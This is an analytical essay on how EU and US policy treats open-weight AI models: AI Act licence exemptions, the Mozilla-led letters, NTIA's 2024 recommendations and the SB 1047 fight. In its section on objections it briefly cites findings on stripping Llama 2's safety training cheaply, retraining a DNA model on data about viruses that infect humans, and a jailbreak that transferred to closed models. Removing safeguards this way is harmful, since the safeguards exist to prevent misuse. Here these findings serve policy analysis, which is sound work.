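Article 53(2) requires public weights, public information about architecture and usage, and a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It does not specify how free the licence must be, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, do so in some detail. They are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

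The European Commission (2025) gives four examples of licence terms that disqualify a model:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- extra licensing once the number of users passes a threshold
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The rule about user numbers excludes models released under Meta's Llama licence from the exemption, even though their weights are public. The licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission.

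The Commission's guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph says that the licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms about attribution and further distribution. Another allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. BigScience released its BLOOM model under a Responsible AI License that forbids a list of uses. Whether such a licence qualifies would depend on how the Commission judged each forbidden use.

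A developer may verify users' identities for security but may not turn people away because of their country of origin. If people must hand over personal data to get the model, the Commission treats the data like payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially.

The exemption does not require the developer to publish the training data or the training code. It is stricter about the licence than "open weights", but looser than the definition LAION used in 2023, which included both the data and the code. The Commission says the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because a free licence need not reveal much about the data.

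### One model under three sets of duties

Suppose a non-profit in Ghent with eight employees trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 1.7 × 10²³ in total. The Commission uses 10²³ as a guide for when a model that generates text counts as general-purpose, so this one probably qualifies. The non-profit publishes the weights in 2026 under a licence that meets all the conditions.

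A non-profit that releases an open model may not have placed it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines placing a model on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A non-profit with no commercial activity could therefore argue that it has no duties. If the release does count, the non-profit must have a copyright policy, publish the training summary and cooperate with the authorities, but it need not write either set of documentation.

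If the non-profit starts charging companies for commercial use, the model loses its exemption, even though its weights and capabilities are the same. The non-profit must then write technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It still needs no quality management system. The model would keep its exemption if the non-profit only sold optional support, provided that the model remained free and worked without it. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and low turnover, don't end the exemption either. If the non-profit counts as a microenterprise, it could sell to a five-person start-up and stay exempt, but not to a hospital.

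Finally, suppose that a much richer developer releases a model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, under the same free licence. Training takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer owes everything in the lower tier, including the documentation, and four more things:

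- evaluations of the model, including adversarial tests
- assessment and reduction of systemic risks
- reports of serious incidents
- cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on

These duties were easier to design for closed models. Protecting weights against theft makes sense only until they are released for anyone to download. After that, the developer can report only the incidents it hears about, because it cannot monitor other people's copies.

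The guidelines limit responsibility for modified models, one of the main worries of people who oppose rules on open models. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the Ghent model, the threshold would be about 5.6 × 10²² calculations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the modification.

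If the original model had systemic risk, anyone whose modification passes the threshold takes on the upper-tier duties for the new version. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the risk. This leaves a gap, because a modification below the threshold that removes a model's safeguards may change its risks considerably without giving the modified version a new provider.

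### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million for breaking these rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure is the ceiling, so even a non-profit with almost no revenue could in theory be fined €15 million.

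Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also complain to the European Commission about its provider, through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They cannot demand documentation that Article 53(2) exempts the provider from supplying, but they could complain about a missing training summary, or argue that the licence or a hidden charge disqualifies the model from the exemption.

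In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left Article 53 unchanged but revised two other rules that matter to developers of open models.

One is Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the maker will get. The list of supplies now expressly includes AI models. As before, suppliers of open source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If a company built a hiring tool on the Ghent model, the non-profit might therefore have to sign an agreement with it, even though the company had only downloaded the file. The amendment may only spell out what lawmakers had intended, because Recital 89 always excluded general-purpose models from the exemption. The duty will also start later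 than planned, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools to 2 December 2027, and for those in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The other change is a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited systems, so the ban applies even to those released under a free licence. It covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. The ban would probably cover an open image generator that has no safeguards and can produce such images as soon as it is installed, but probably not one that can do so only after someone else has retrained it extensively. Recital 12 adds that the corrective measures expected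 of a developer depend on how it released the system, and mentions open source releases, which is a rare concession to developers who no longer control the copies.

### The letter of 13 November 2025

The main provisions for open models had been law for over a year when Mozilla coordinated its letter on open source and digital sovereignty. The signatories did not ask to change them. They addressed the letter to French President Emmanuel Macron, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, five days before a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin.

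MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core* (2025) counts 44 signatories, but the letter has 45 including Mozilla, all of them organisations. Of the six organisations that signed in July 2023, only GitHub did not sign again. Mistral, which had pursued its interests separately in 2023, this time signed alongside LAION and EleutherAI. Other AI developers that signed included Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and the French laboratory Kyutai. Three Wikimedia organisations, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and software companies such as Red Hat and Nextcloud also signed.

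Mozilla and the others asked for five things:

1. Public bodies should stop favouring proprietary technology when they buy software, and should weigh sovereignty, total cost and compatibility.
2. The EU and its members should fund open source AI, for example through a new EU Sovereign Tech Fund and the planned European Competitiveness Fund.
3. Open source and public interest projects should have reserved capacity on publicly funded computers, such as those of the EU's AI factories.
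4. Governments should make more public data available for training, while protecting privacy and other rights.
5. Existing advice centres and supervisory authorities should support developers and users of open source AI.

In 2023 the signers had mostly asked lawmakers not to impose restrictions, or to impose them only on larger developers. Now they were asking for contracts, money, computers and data. The one clear precedent was LAION's April 2023 request for public supercomputers, though LAION had wanted Europe to build new machines and Mozilla's coalition asked mainly for a share of Europe's existing ones.

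LAION had treated sovereignty as one reason among several to spare open models from regulation, but in 2025 the signatories treated it as the main reason to pay for them. They argued that governments depend less on any one supplier when they can inspect and adapt software and run it where they like. That is plausible for a ministry that runs an open model on its own computers, but it applies less to dependence on whoever trains the next model or makes the chips.

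The signers also had more to gain directly. Red Hat and Nextcloud sell services around open source software, and a change in public purchasing could bring them customers. Mistral and Black Forest Labs sell closed models alongside their open ones, and the letter did not explain whether a company with both should qualify for support.

The Digital Omnibus, the first major change to the AI Act after the letter, included none of the five requests. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, six days after the letter, so officials must have drafted most of it beforehand. Its relief for smaller companies, such as simpler documentation for high-risk systems, depends on their size and not on whether they publish their work. Spending decisions would be a fairer test of the letter's influence. But the Commission had proposed the European Competitiveness Fund in July 2025, four months before the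 letter, so a grant from it to an open source project would be weak evidence that the signers had persuaded anyone.

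## The Mozilla statement and the letters to Washington, October 2023 to July 2024

On 30 October 2023, while EU negotiators worked on the AI Act, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. Over the next five months, supporters of open models issued a statement organised by Mozilla, a letter to Biden from investors and company founders, and a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from non-profits and academics. In July 2024 the department advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being. The signers broadly wanted this outcome, but no restriction had been in force, and many other people had given the department similar advice.

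### The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, a day after the order and a day before the UK opened its AI Safety Summit. The signers admitted that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but said that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that governments could rush into the wrong kind of regulation and concentrate power in a few companies.

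The signers called for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, with three aims:

1. to understand AI's capabilities, risks and harms sooner, through independent research and shared knowledge
2. to increase public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems
3. to lower the barriers for new companies and groups that want to build responsible AI

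The page shows 82 names and a total of 1,821 signatures. More than 1,500 people had signed by 7 November, according to Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), so over four fifths of the signatures came in the first week.

Two of the 82 signatories were serving ministers for digital affairs, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. Barrot's signature is poor evidence that the statement persuaded a government, because President Macron was already lobbying for Mistral. Three people from Mistral signed, including its chief executive, Arthur Mensch. So did Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Eight signatories listed an affiliation with Mozilla.

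Many other signatories had no model to sell, and several were prominent critics of the industry. Joy Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Abeba Birhane, then a Mozilla fellow, later led the study of regulatory capture in news articles. Leading figures from three digital rights groups also signed: Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Brett Solomon of Access Now and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

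The signers were so varied that the statement was hard to dismiss as company lobbying, but they could agree on very little policy. They acknowledged "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". One signer, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, had co-written the brief against exempting the original developers of general-purpose AI from the EU's rules. Another, Jenia Jitsev, was the scientific director of LAION, which had asked the European Parliament in September to regulate applications instead.

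The signers therefore named no bill, clause or threshold, although the executive order was a day old and the AI Act was in trilogue. The statement's aims could support arguments both for and against a rule that a government test every very large model before its developer publishes the weights. The tests would serve the second aim by helping regulators examine the model, but they could conflict with the third, because a new developer might not have the money to wait. Readers can't compare the statement with a later law clause by clause, as they can with the July 2023 position paper.

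Mozilla was more specific when it spoke for itself. In *A Third Way on AI*, Mark Surman of Mozilla and a co-author listed well-designed regulation, alongside open markets and open source, among the means of governing AI responsibly. They disliked the talk of licensing large language models at the UK summit. They liked much of the executive order, including the consultation on open weights, and wrote that this kind of careful process was exactly the statement's goal. Biden had ordered the consultation the day before the statement, so the statement did not bring it about.

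### The November letter to President Biden

Andreessen Horowitz sent its letter to Biden within days of the order. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed it, along with Mensch, LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, and Amjad Masad of the software company Replit. Another signer was Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea", as the Press Herald reported. Mensch and LeCun thus signed both this letter and a statement whose organiser wanted regulation.

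The signers feared that the order would restrict open source AI. McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, a post by an engineer who had signed, complained of its "broad definitions". The letter objected in particular to the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under the order, such a model

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts)
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
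- is applicable in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after an easy modification

The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks: evading human control, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

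The words about easy modification matter most to developers of open models, since anyone who has the weights can retrain them. Size alone did not bring a model under the definition, so a model with 70 billion parameters would have fallen outside it if it gave no real help with weapons, cyberattacks or similar dangers, even after retraining. The order required developers of certain dual-use models to report to the government, including on the results of safety tests, but it did not forbid anyone to release weights. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, according to the Press Herald. Horowitz was still attacking the order in February 2024, arguing that its threshold for reporting, based on the computation used in training, was too difficult to enforce, according to Axios' *AI startups and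 academics get louder in DC* (2024).

Other supporters of open models were less alarmed. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called the order good news "on paper" but expected much to depend on the details. Arvind Narayanan had signed the Mozilla statement.

The letter also falsely claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black box problem, which is that researchers cannot fully explain how AI models reach their outputs. Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in written evidence to the UK Parliament. Casado and Carmack both later conceded that it was wrong. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter and, like some signatories of the pause letter, he had signed without agreeing with every line.

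The Commerce Department was still using the order's definition in July 2024, so the letter had not succeeded in narrowing it by then. The department did criticize the parameter count, but partly for being too lenient. NTIA's *Recommendations* noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had too few parameters (8 billion) to meet the definition, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B, which met it, on a number of benchmarks. A better definition might therefore have covered more models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

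### The March 2024 letter to the Commerce Department

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on open models by 27 March 2024. Two days before the consultation closed, Mozilla, CDT and their co-signers sent the letter *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) to Raimondo, who had to make a recommendation, and copied 23 other officials.

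The signatories were 23 organisations and 24 academics. The organisations ranged from the National Fair Housing Alliance to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and included two non-profit developers of open models, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. No AI company signed under its own name, but the trade group Chamber of Progress signed, as did Pineau, who was listed under McGill University here and under Meta on Mozilla's statement.

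The signatories did not claim that openness is always beneficial. They argued that officials should judge open models by their marginal risk. If someone says that open models make disinformation easier, for example, officials should compare them with closed image generators such as DALL-E 3 and with older tools such as Photoshop. The letter also contained requests that officials could grant or refuse:

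- find better measures of a model's risk than the computing power used to train it
- enforce existing laws against particular harms, such as civil rights law, in preference to broad restrictions on models
- consult the public before imposing any export controls on AI models
- include the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science in the decision, as well as those responsible for national security
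- support research into open approaches, and develop standards for testing and releasing open models

Export controls were the most immediate worry. Alan Estevez, who oversaw them at the Commerce Department, had said in December 2023 that a team was working on what to do about large language models. The signatories argued that broad controls might be impractical and could damage the economy, as encryption controls had once held back online commerce. They also raised a constitutional objection, citing two US appeals court opinions that treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech, though one of the opinions was later withdrawn. Whether these precedents extend to weights is uncertain, because people write and read source code to exchange ideas but cannot read billions of numerical weights that way. NTIA later wrote that the courts would have to decide which restrictions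 on weights affected expression.

Mozilla (2024) summarised the letter as asking for policy to focus on AI applications more than on models, which is close to LAION's position of September 2023. The letter itself was milder. Its signatories opposed "heavy-handed" restrictions on weights but accepted tailored measures against well-defined marginal risks.

### Objections to open release and the signers' answers

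A month before Mozilla's statement, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made a detailed case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open source software had brought large benefits and that developers could safely publish most existing models. But they thought that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to release, at least at first, because users could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall the weights. They also doubted the comparison with ordinary software, where developers can usually patch the bugs that outsiders find, because a flaw in an AI model can be much harder to correct. They argued that developers could obtain many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers deeper access.

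Several comments to the Commerce Department supported these fears, and NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes them in its notes. OpenAI reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI could not have stopped them. OpenAI had an interest in this argument because it sold access to closed models, but the argument exposes a weakness in Mozilla's statement, which treated abuse of open models and abuse of closed models as the same problem.

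The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Within a month of its release, somebody had retrained it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave dangerous abilities out of an open model is "far from final". NTIA also cited a finding that removing the safety training from one version of Llama 2 cost less than $200.

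The signers responded mainly by pointing to marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. They argued that closed models have weaknesses too and that dangerous information is often available in books and on the internet, so restricting weights might achieve little. GitHub, which did not sign the March letter, told NTIA that the evidence so far did not justify government restrictions. Surman and his co-author wanted developers to explore ways of releasing models responsibly, and feared that a rush to shut down open source AI would mean losing its benefits.

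But the same test can count against open models. The March letter relied on a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that set out how to assess marginal risk. The test supports the letter's case on disinformation, the letter's own example, but Kapoor and colleagues found that open models do increase the risk of intimate images being made without the subject's consent. The letter did not mention this finding, although Kapoor signed it. Many of the image models involved were also too small to count as dual-use under the executive order, so a rule based on the order's definition would have missed them.

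The signers' second answer was that safety research needs open weights. With the weights, an auditor can attack a model more strongly, retrain it and study its internal workings. EleutherAI told NTIA that even researchers at Google had depended on its open models and data to study a potentially harmful behaviour, language models' memorisation of their training data. This shows that researchers need access, but not that everybody does. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, suggested that developers could offer many of the same benefits through controlled access. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology replied that many academic developers of biological models lack the time and money to manage such access.

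Seger and colleagues discussed a research finding that could support either side. A method for bypassing Llama 2's safeguards also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. Attackers can therefore use an open model to practise attacks on a closed one, and researchers can use it to find the weakness first.

Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides had different models in mind. The signers pointed to the lack of evidence against models that people could already download. Seger and colleagues worried mainly about more capable models that nobody had yet released, and the record of existing models could not settle how dangerous those would be.

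### What the Commerce Department recommended

NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events before publishing its report on 30 July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were currently appropriate or that they never would be. The agency added that a ban on release would make it harder to collect evidence, but accepted that proof of danger might appear only after developers had released the models.

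NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor the risks. For each one, the government would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign and prepare possible responses. It would also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in open ones. If closed models began to give serious help with biological weapons, officials would have that long to act before open models could do the same. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

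In its announcement, "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" (2024), NTIA said it was embracing openness, and Raimondo used the same phrase in a statement quoted by FedScoop. The Open Technology Institute, which had signed the March letter, welcomed the report's broad approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). The recommendations were more guarded than the announcement because NTIA wanted the government to be able to restrict weights, or require a licence before release, if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

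The report met several requests in the March letter. NTIA assessed marginal risk throughout. It agreed that computing power was only a rough first guide, listed ten factors that officials should consider, and suggested subsidies for open models. It also wanted legal experts and social scientists involved alongside technical specialists. But it named the Export Administration Act as one possible basis for restricting models, despite the signatories' objections to broad export controls. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should undergo testing before their developers published the weights, whereas the signatories had asked for better testing standards, not compulsory tests.

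NTIA cited the March letter at least three times. In two notes it quoted the letter on the benefits of open models for research, and in one of these it also quoted the letter on economic growth. In the third, on marginal risk, it quoted 17 submissions, including those of Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and the US Chamber of Commerce, and then added the letter as further reading. Kapoor and colleagues had also published their framework a month before the letter. NTIA would very probably have assessed marginal risk without the letter.

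Neither the Mozilla statement nor the letter to Biden appears in the notes on marginal risk, on most of the risks and benefits, or on the recommendations. NTIA did cite the longer comments that Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz each submitted. Where its recommendations raised the First Amendment, it cited CDT's own comment, not the joint letter. These choices are consistent with the research on public comments, which found that officials valued data and technical recommendations. NTIA had also asked specific questions, while the joint letter covered only broad points of consensus, leaving the detail to its signatories' own comments.

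The March letter's effect is harder to judge than that of the letters on the AI Act, because the signatories mostly asked officials not to act. The Commerce Department had published no draft restriction to compare with the report. Estevez's remark shows that officials were discussing controls on language models, but not that they were close to imposing any. The letter may have strengthened the case within the department against controls, but it is not the best explanation for the outcome, because so many companies, researchers and associations were making similar arguments.

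### How members of Congress used the statement

Almost ten months after Mozilla published its statement, two politicians cited it in an official letter opposing California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Anna Eshoo, a former member of that committee, sent the letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of California's State Assembly, on 19 August 2024. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that openness was critical to the transparency and safety of highly capable AI systems, and gave the statement as their source.

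The statement is a weak source for that claim. Its signers asserted that openness makes AI safer but offered no data, and their long list of respected names had come to serve as evidence. The citation doesn't show that the statement changed either woman's mind, since both had opposed the bill in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom four days earlier. They credited their conclusion largely to consultations with the committee's expert staff.

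Lofgren had relied on a different source, NTIA's eight-day-old report, in a letter of 7 August to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee, 2024). She cited the report as a reason not to discourage the release of open models. It suited her purpose better because it came from a federal agency that had examined the risks and made a recommendation. Lofgren used NTIA's conclusion about restrictions, and NTIA did not cite the March letter in the notes to its recommendations, though the letter might still have reached the California debate indirectly through the report.

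## Letters against California's SB 1047 and what followed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the most powerful AI models guard against catastrophes. Over the following months, investors, start-ups, academics, non-profits, trade groups and members of Congress wrote more than ten letters and statements against it, and many of them predicted that companies would stop releasing open models. Wiener amended the bill in August, and the changes were closer to the AI company Anthropic's proposals than to those of the open source organisations. The legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He did not mention open models in his reasons.

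### What the bill required

By the summer of 2024, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that no model then available was that powerful. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, test the model for the ability to cause "critical harm", hire an auditor and certify the remaining risks under penalty of perjury. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks that did more than $500 million of damage. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of such harm. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the rules, and the state's Attorney General could sue developers who broke them. Two duties worried people who release model weights. The tests and assurances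 had to cover derivatives, including those strangers might make after release. Developers also had to be able to shut the model down, which is impossible once other people have copies.

### Policy groups, start-ups and investors

Policy groups sent a joint letter on 14 June, according to ALEC Action (2024), one of the signatories. The copy published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) lists ten people, nine of whom represented eight mostly free-market organisations, such as the R Street Institute. The signatories conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They argued that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse the model. This overstated the duty, since the bill said that reasonable assurance did not mean full or even practical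 certainty. They asked the legislature to change the bill substantially or withdraw it.

Y Combinator, a start-up investor, wrote a letter that over 140 technology companies signed. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists the signatories' four objections: liability for other people's misuse, fixed thresholds, vague wording, and a shutdown requirement that could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Few start-ups could have afforded to train a model covered by the bill. They had more reason to worry about access to other companies' models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports the fear that companies like Meta would close off their models to limit their liability, leaving smaller firms with nothing to build on.

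Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case, in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August. The venture capital firm, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, cited the bill section by section. It argued that the bill set no minimum size or cost for derivatives, so anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. Wiener had written in May that only the developer of the original model would have duties. Either reading was bad for open models, because under the firm's, start-ups that adapted a model would have had to comply, and under Wiener's, the company that published it would have had to answer for what all those start-ups did with it.

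The firm also complained that the bill offered open models no real benefit. The bill mentioned tax credits, but the legislature would have had to enact them separately. An advisory committee on open source could issue guidelines, but the firm thought these could only add to the duties that every covered model already had.

Opponents contradicted each other about the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz expected the bill to cover many start-ups before long, because the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The policy groups pointed out that computing was also getting cheaper, so a competitor could train an equally large model six months later for less than $100 million and have no obligations under the bill. If 10²⁶ calculations cost $120 million one year and the price then fell by a quarter, the same training run would cost $90 million and the bill would not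 cover it.

The policy groups read the bill more accurately, because a small company would have had to spend over $100 million on a single model before the rules applied. Andreessen Horowitz replied that early-stage start-ups routinely spent that much, but its evidence showed only that several had raised more than $100 million from investors, not that they had spent it on one training run. Its stronger objection was that the Frontier Model Division could rewrite the definition from 2027 and that the bill put no limits on how.

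### Academics and open source organisations

In early August, faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, as did postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, which led a business coalition against the bill, reported their objections. The signatories feared that companies would release fewer open models for them to study. They also called forecasts of AI risk unscientific and thought the bill's near-term exemptions for open-weight models were insufficient. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar argument in *Fortune* on 6 August, asking how universities would train students who lacked access to good models.

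Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on 8 August. Mozilla (2024) and its partners praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and asked for changes rather than withdrawal:

1. Define "reasonable assurance" more precisely, in consultation with open source developers, academics and businesses.
2. Reconsider duties that a developer acting in good faith might be unable to meet, especially the duty to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives.
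3. Require the Frontier Model Division to update the criteria for covered models regularly, in consultation with the same groups and civil society.
4. Broaden the definition of an open source model, so that it included models released with some legal or technical limits on their use.

The fourth request went against the strict definition that LAION had used in 2023, when EleutherAI and Hugging Face were its partners.

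Mozilla and its partners compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Anthropic (2024) had rejected a similar comparison two weeks earlier, in a letter to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. It agreed that a court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop. But it argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so has a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

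Anthropic's answer works better for closed models, because others can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open one. So after release, the developer of an open model is in much the same position as the maker of the word processor. But the comparison leaves out that before release, the developer can test what the model would do without its safeguards and decide whether to publish it.

### Members of Congress and trade groups

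In a House Science Committee letter to Wiener on 7 August, Zoe Lofgren wrote that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for downstream misuse, and predicted that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move into state politics.

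One sentence in the eight members' letter closely resembles a passage in Mozilla's. Mozilla and its partners had objected to certifying outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", and had warned of harm to users' rights such as privacy. A week later the members wrote that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining end users' rights, including privacy. Whoever drafted the second letter had probably read the first, though both could have drawn on another source.

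Eight trade and policy groups then quoted the members' sentence in their own letter to Newsom, which R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates to 27 August. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, signed alongside R Street, Chamber of Progress, TechFreedom, Engine, Context Fund, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The groups mainly objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical" and did not mention open source models.

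The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna when it wrote to Newsom, so the letters opposing the bill were not all independent judgements. On 30 August, two more trade associations, the software group SIIA (2024) and a consumer technology group, asked for a veto, citing concerns about innovation, California's economy and national security.

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched with over 50 other organisations, issued a short statement in favour of a veto. It repeated concerns it had raised in May that the bill would place undue burdens on open source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems.

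### The veto letter and its 228 names

Three professors at Berkeley, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, head the list of signatories to *Open Letter*, a web petition asking Newsom for a veto. By mid-September the list had 228 entries. Sorted roughly by the job titles that people gave, they break down as follows:

| Occupation | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and chief officers of companies | 97 | 43% |
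| Other company staff | 45 | 20% |
| University staff and students | 21 | 9% |
| Investors | 19 | 8% |
| Policy groups | 15 | 7% |
| Other or unclear | 31 | 14% |

About seven in ten entries belong to people who worked for, ran or invested in companies, so the list is less academic than the names at the top make it look. Only nine entries belong to professors, including Yann LeCun, who listed his post at New York University rather than his job at Meta.

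At least four people appear twice on the list (Ron Williams, Bryan Vann, Mike Maples and Dean Gebert), so there are no more than 224 signers. Three of the four worked for the start-up Kindo, which has nine entries but only six signers. Seven signers were from Black Forest Labs, including Robin Rombach, who had signed LAION's first letter in 2023. At least five of the ten signers of the policy groups' letter also signed this one.

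The text is a few sentences long. The signers said the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses, but named no clause that would do so. They did not mention the amendments made a month earlier. They said they favoured regulation "grounded in evidence", but offered no evidence about this bill.

Some of the signers' messages to Newsom are more specific. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that open source developers rely on models trained by large organisations, and that the bill would make publishing weights far too risky for those organisations. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the amended bill's standard of "reasonable care". He argued that companies would have to guess what a court would find reasonable and that copying everyone else would be safest, so nobody would try new approaches to safety. Other messages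 provide little evidence of individual opinion, because three contain the same words, that the bill "will kill open-source development of models", and another twelve consist only of a placeholder with the signer's name.

### The letters in favour

The bill also had well-known supporters. On 7 August, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Bengio and Hinton had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Russell was a professor at Berkeley. Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, had founded Creative Commons, one of the six organisations behind the July 2023 paper on the EU's AI Act.

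The four stressed that under the bill, developers would need no licence or permission, would assess their own risks, and would not automatically be liable for a catastrophe. They added that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That does not quite follow, because a company must pay for tests and audits even if the danger never appears. They did not discuss open models, so they did not answer the main complaint of Mozilla and the AI Alliance.

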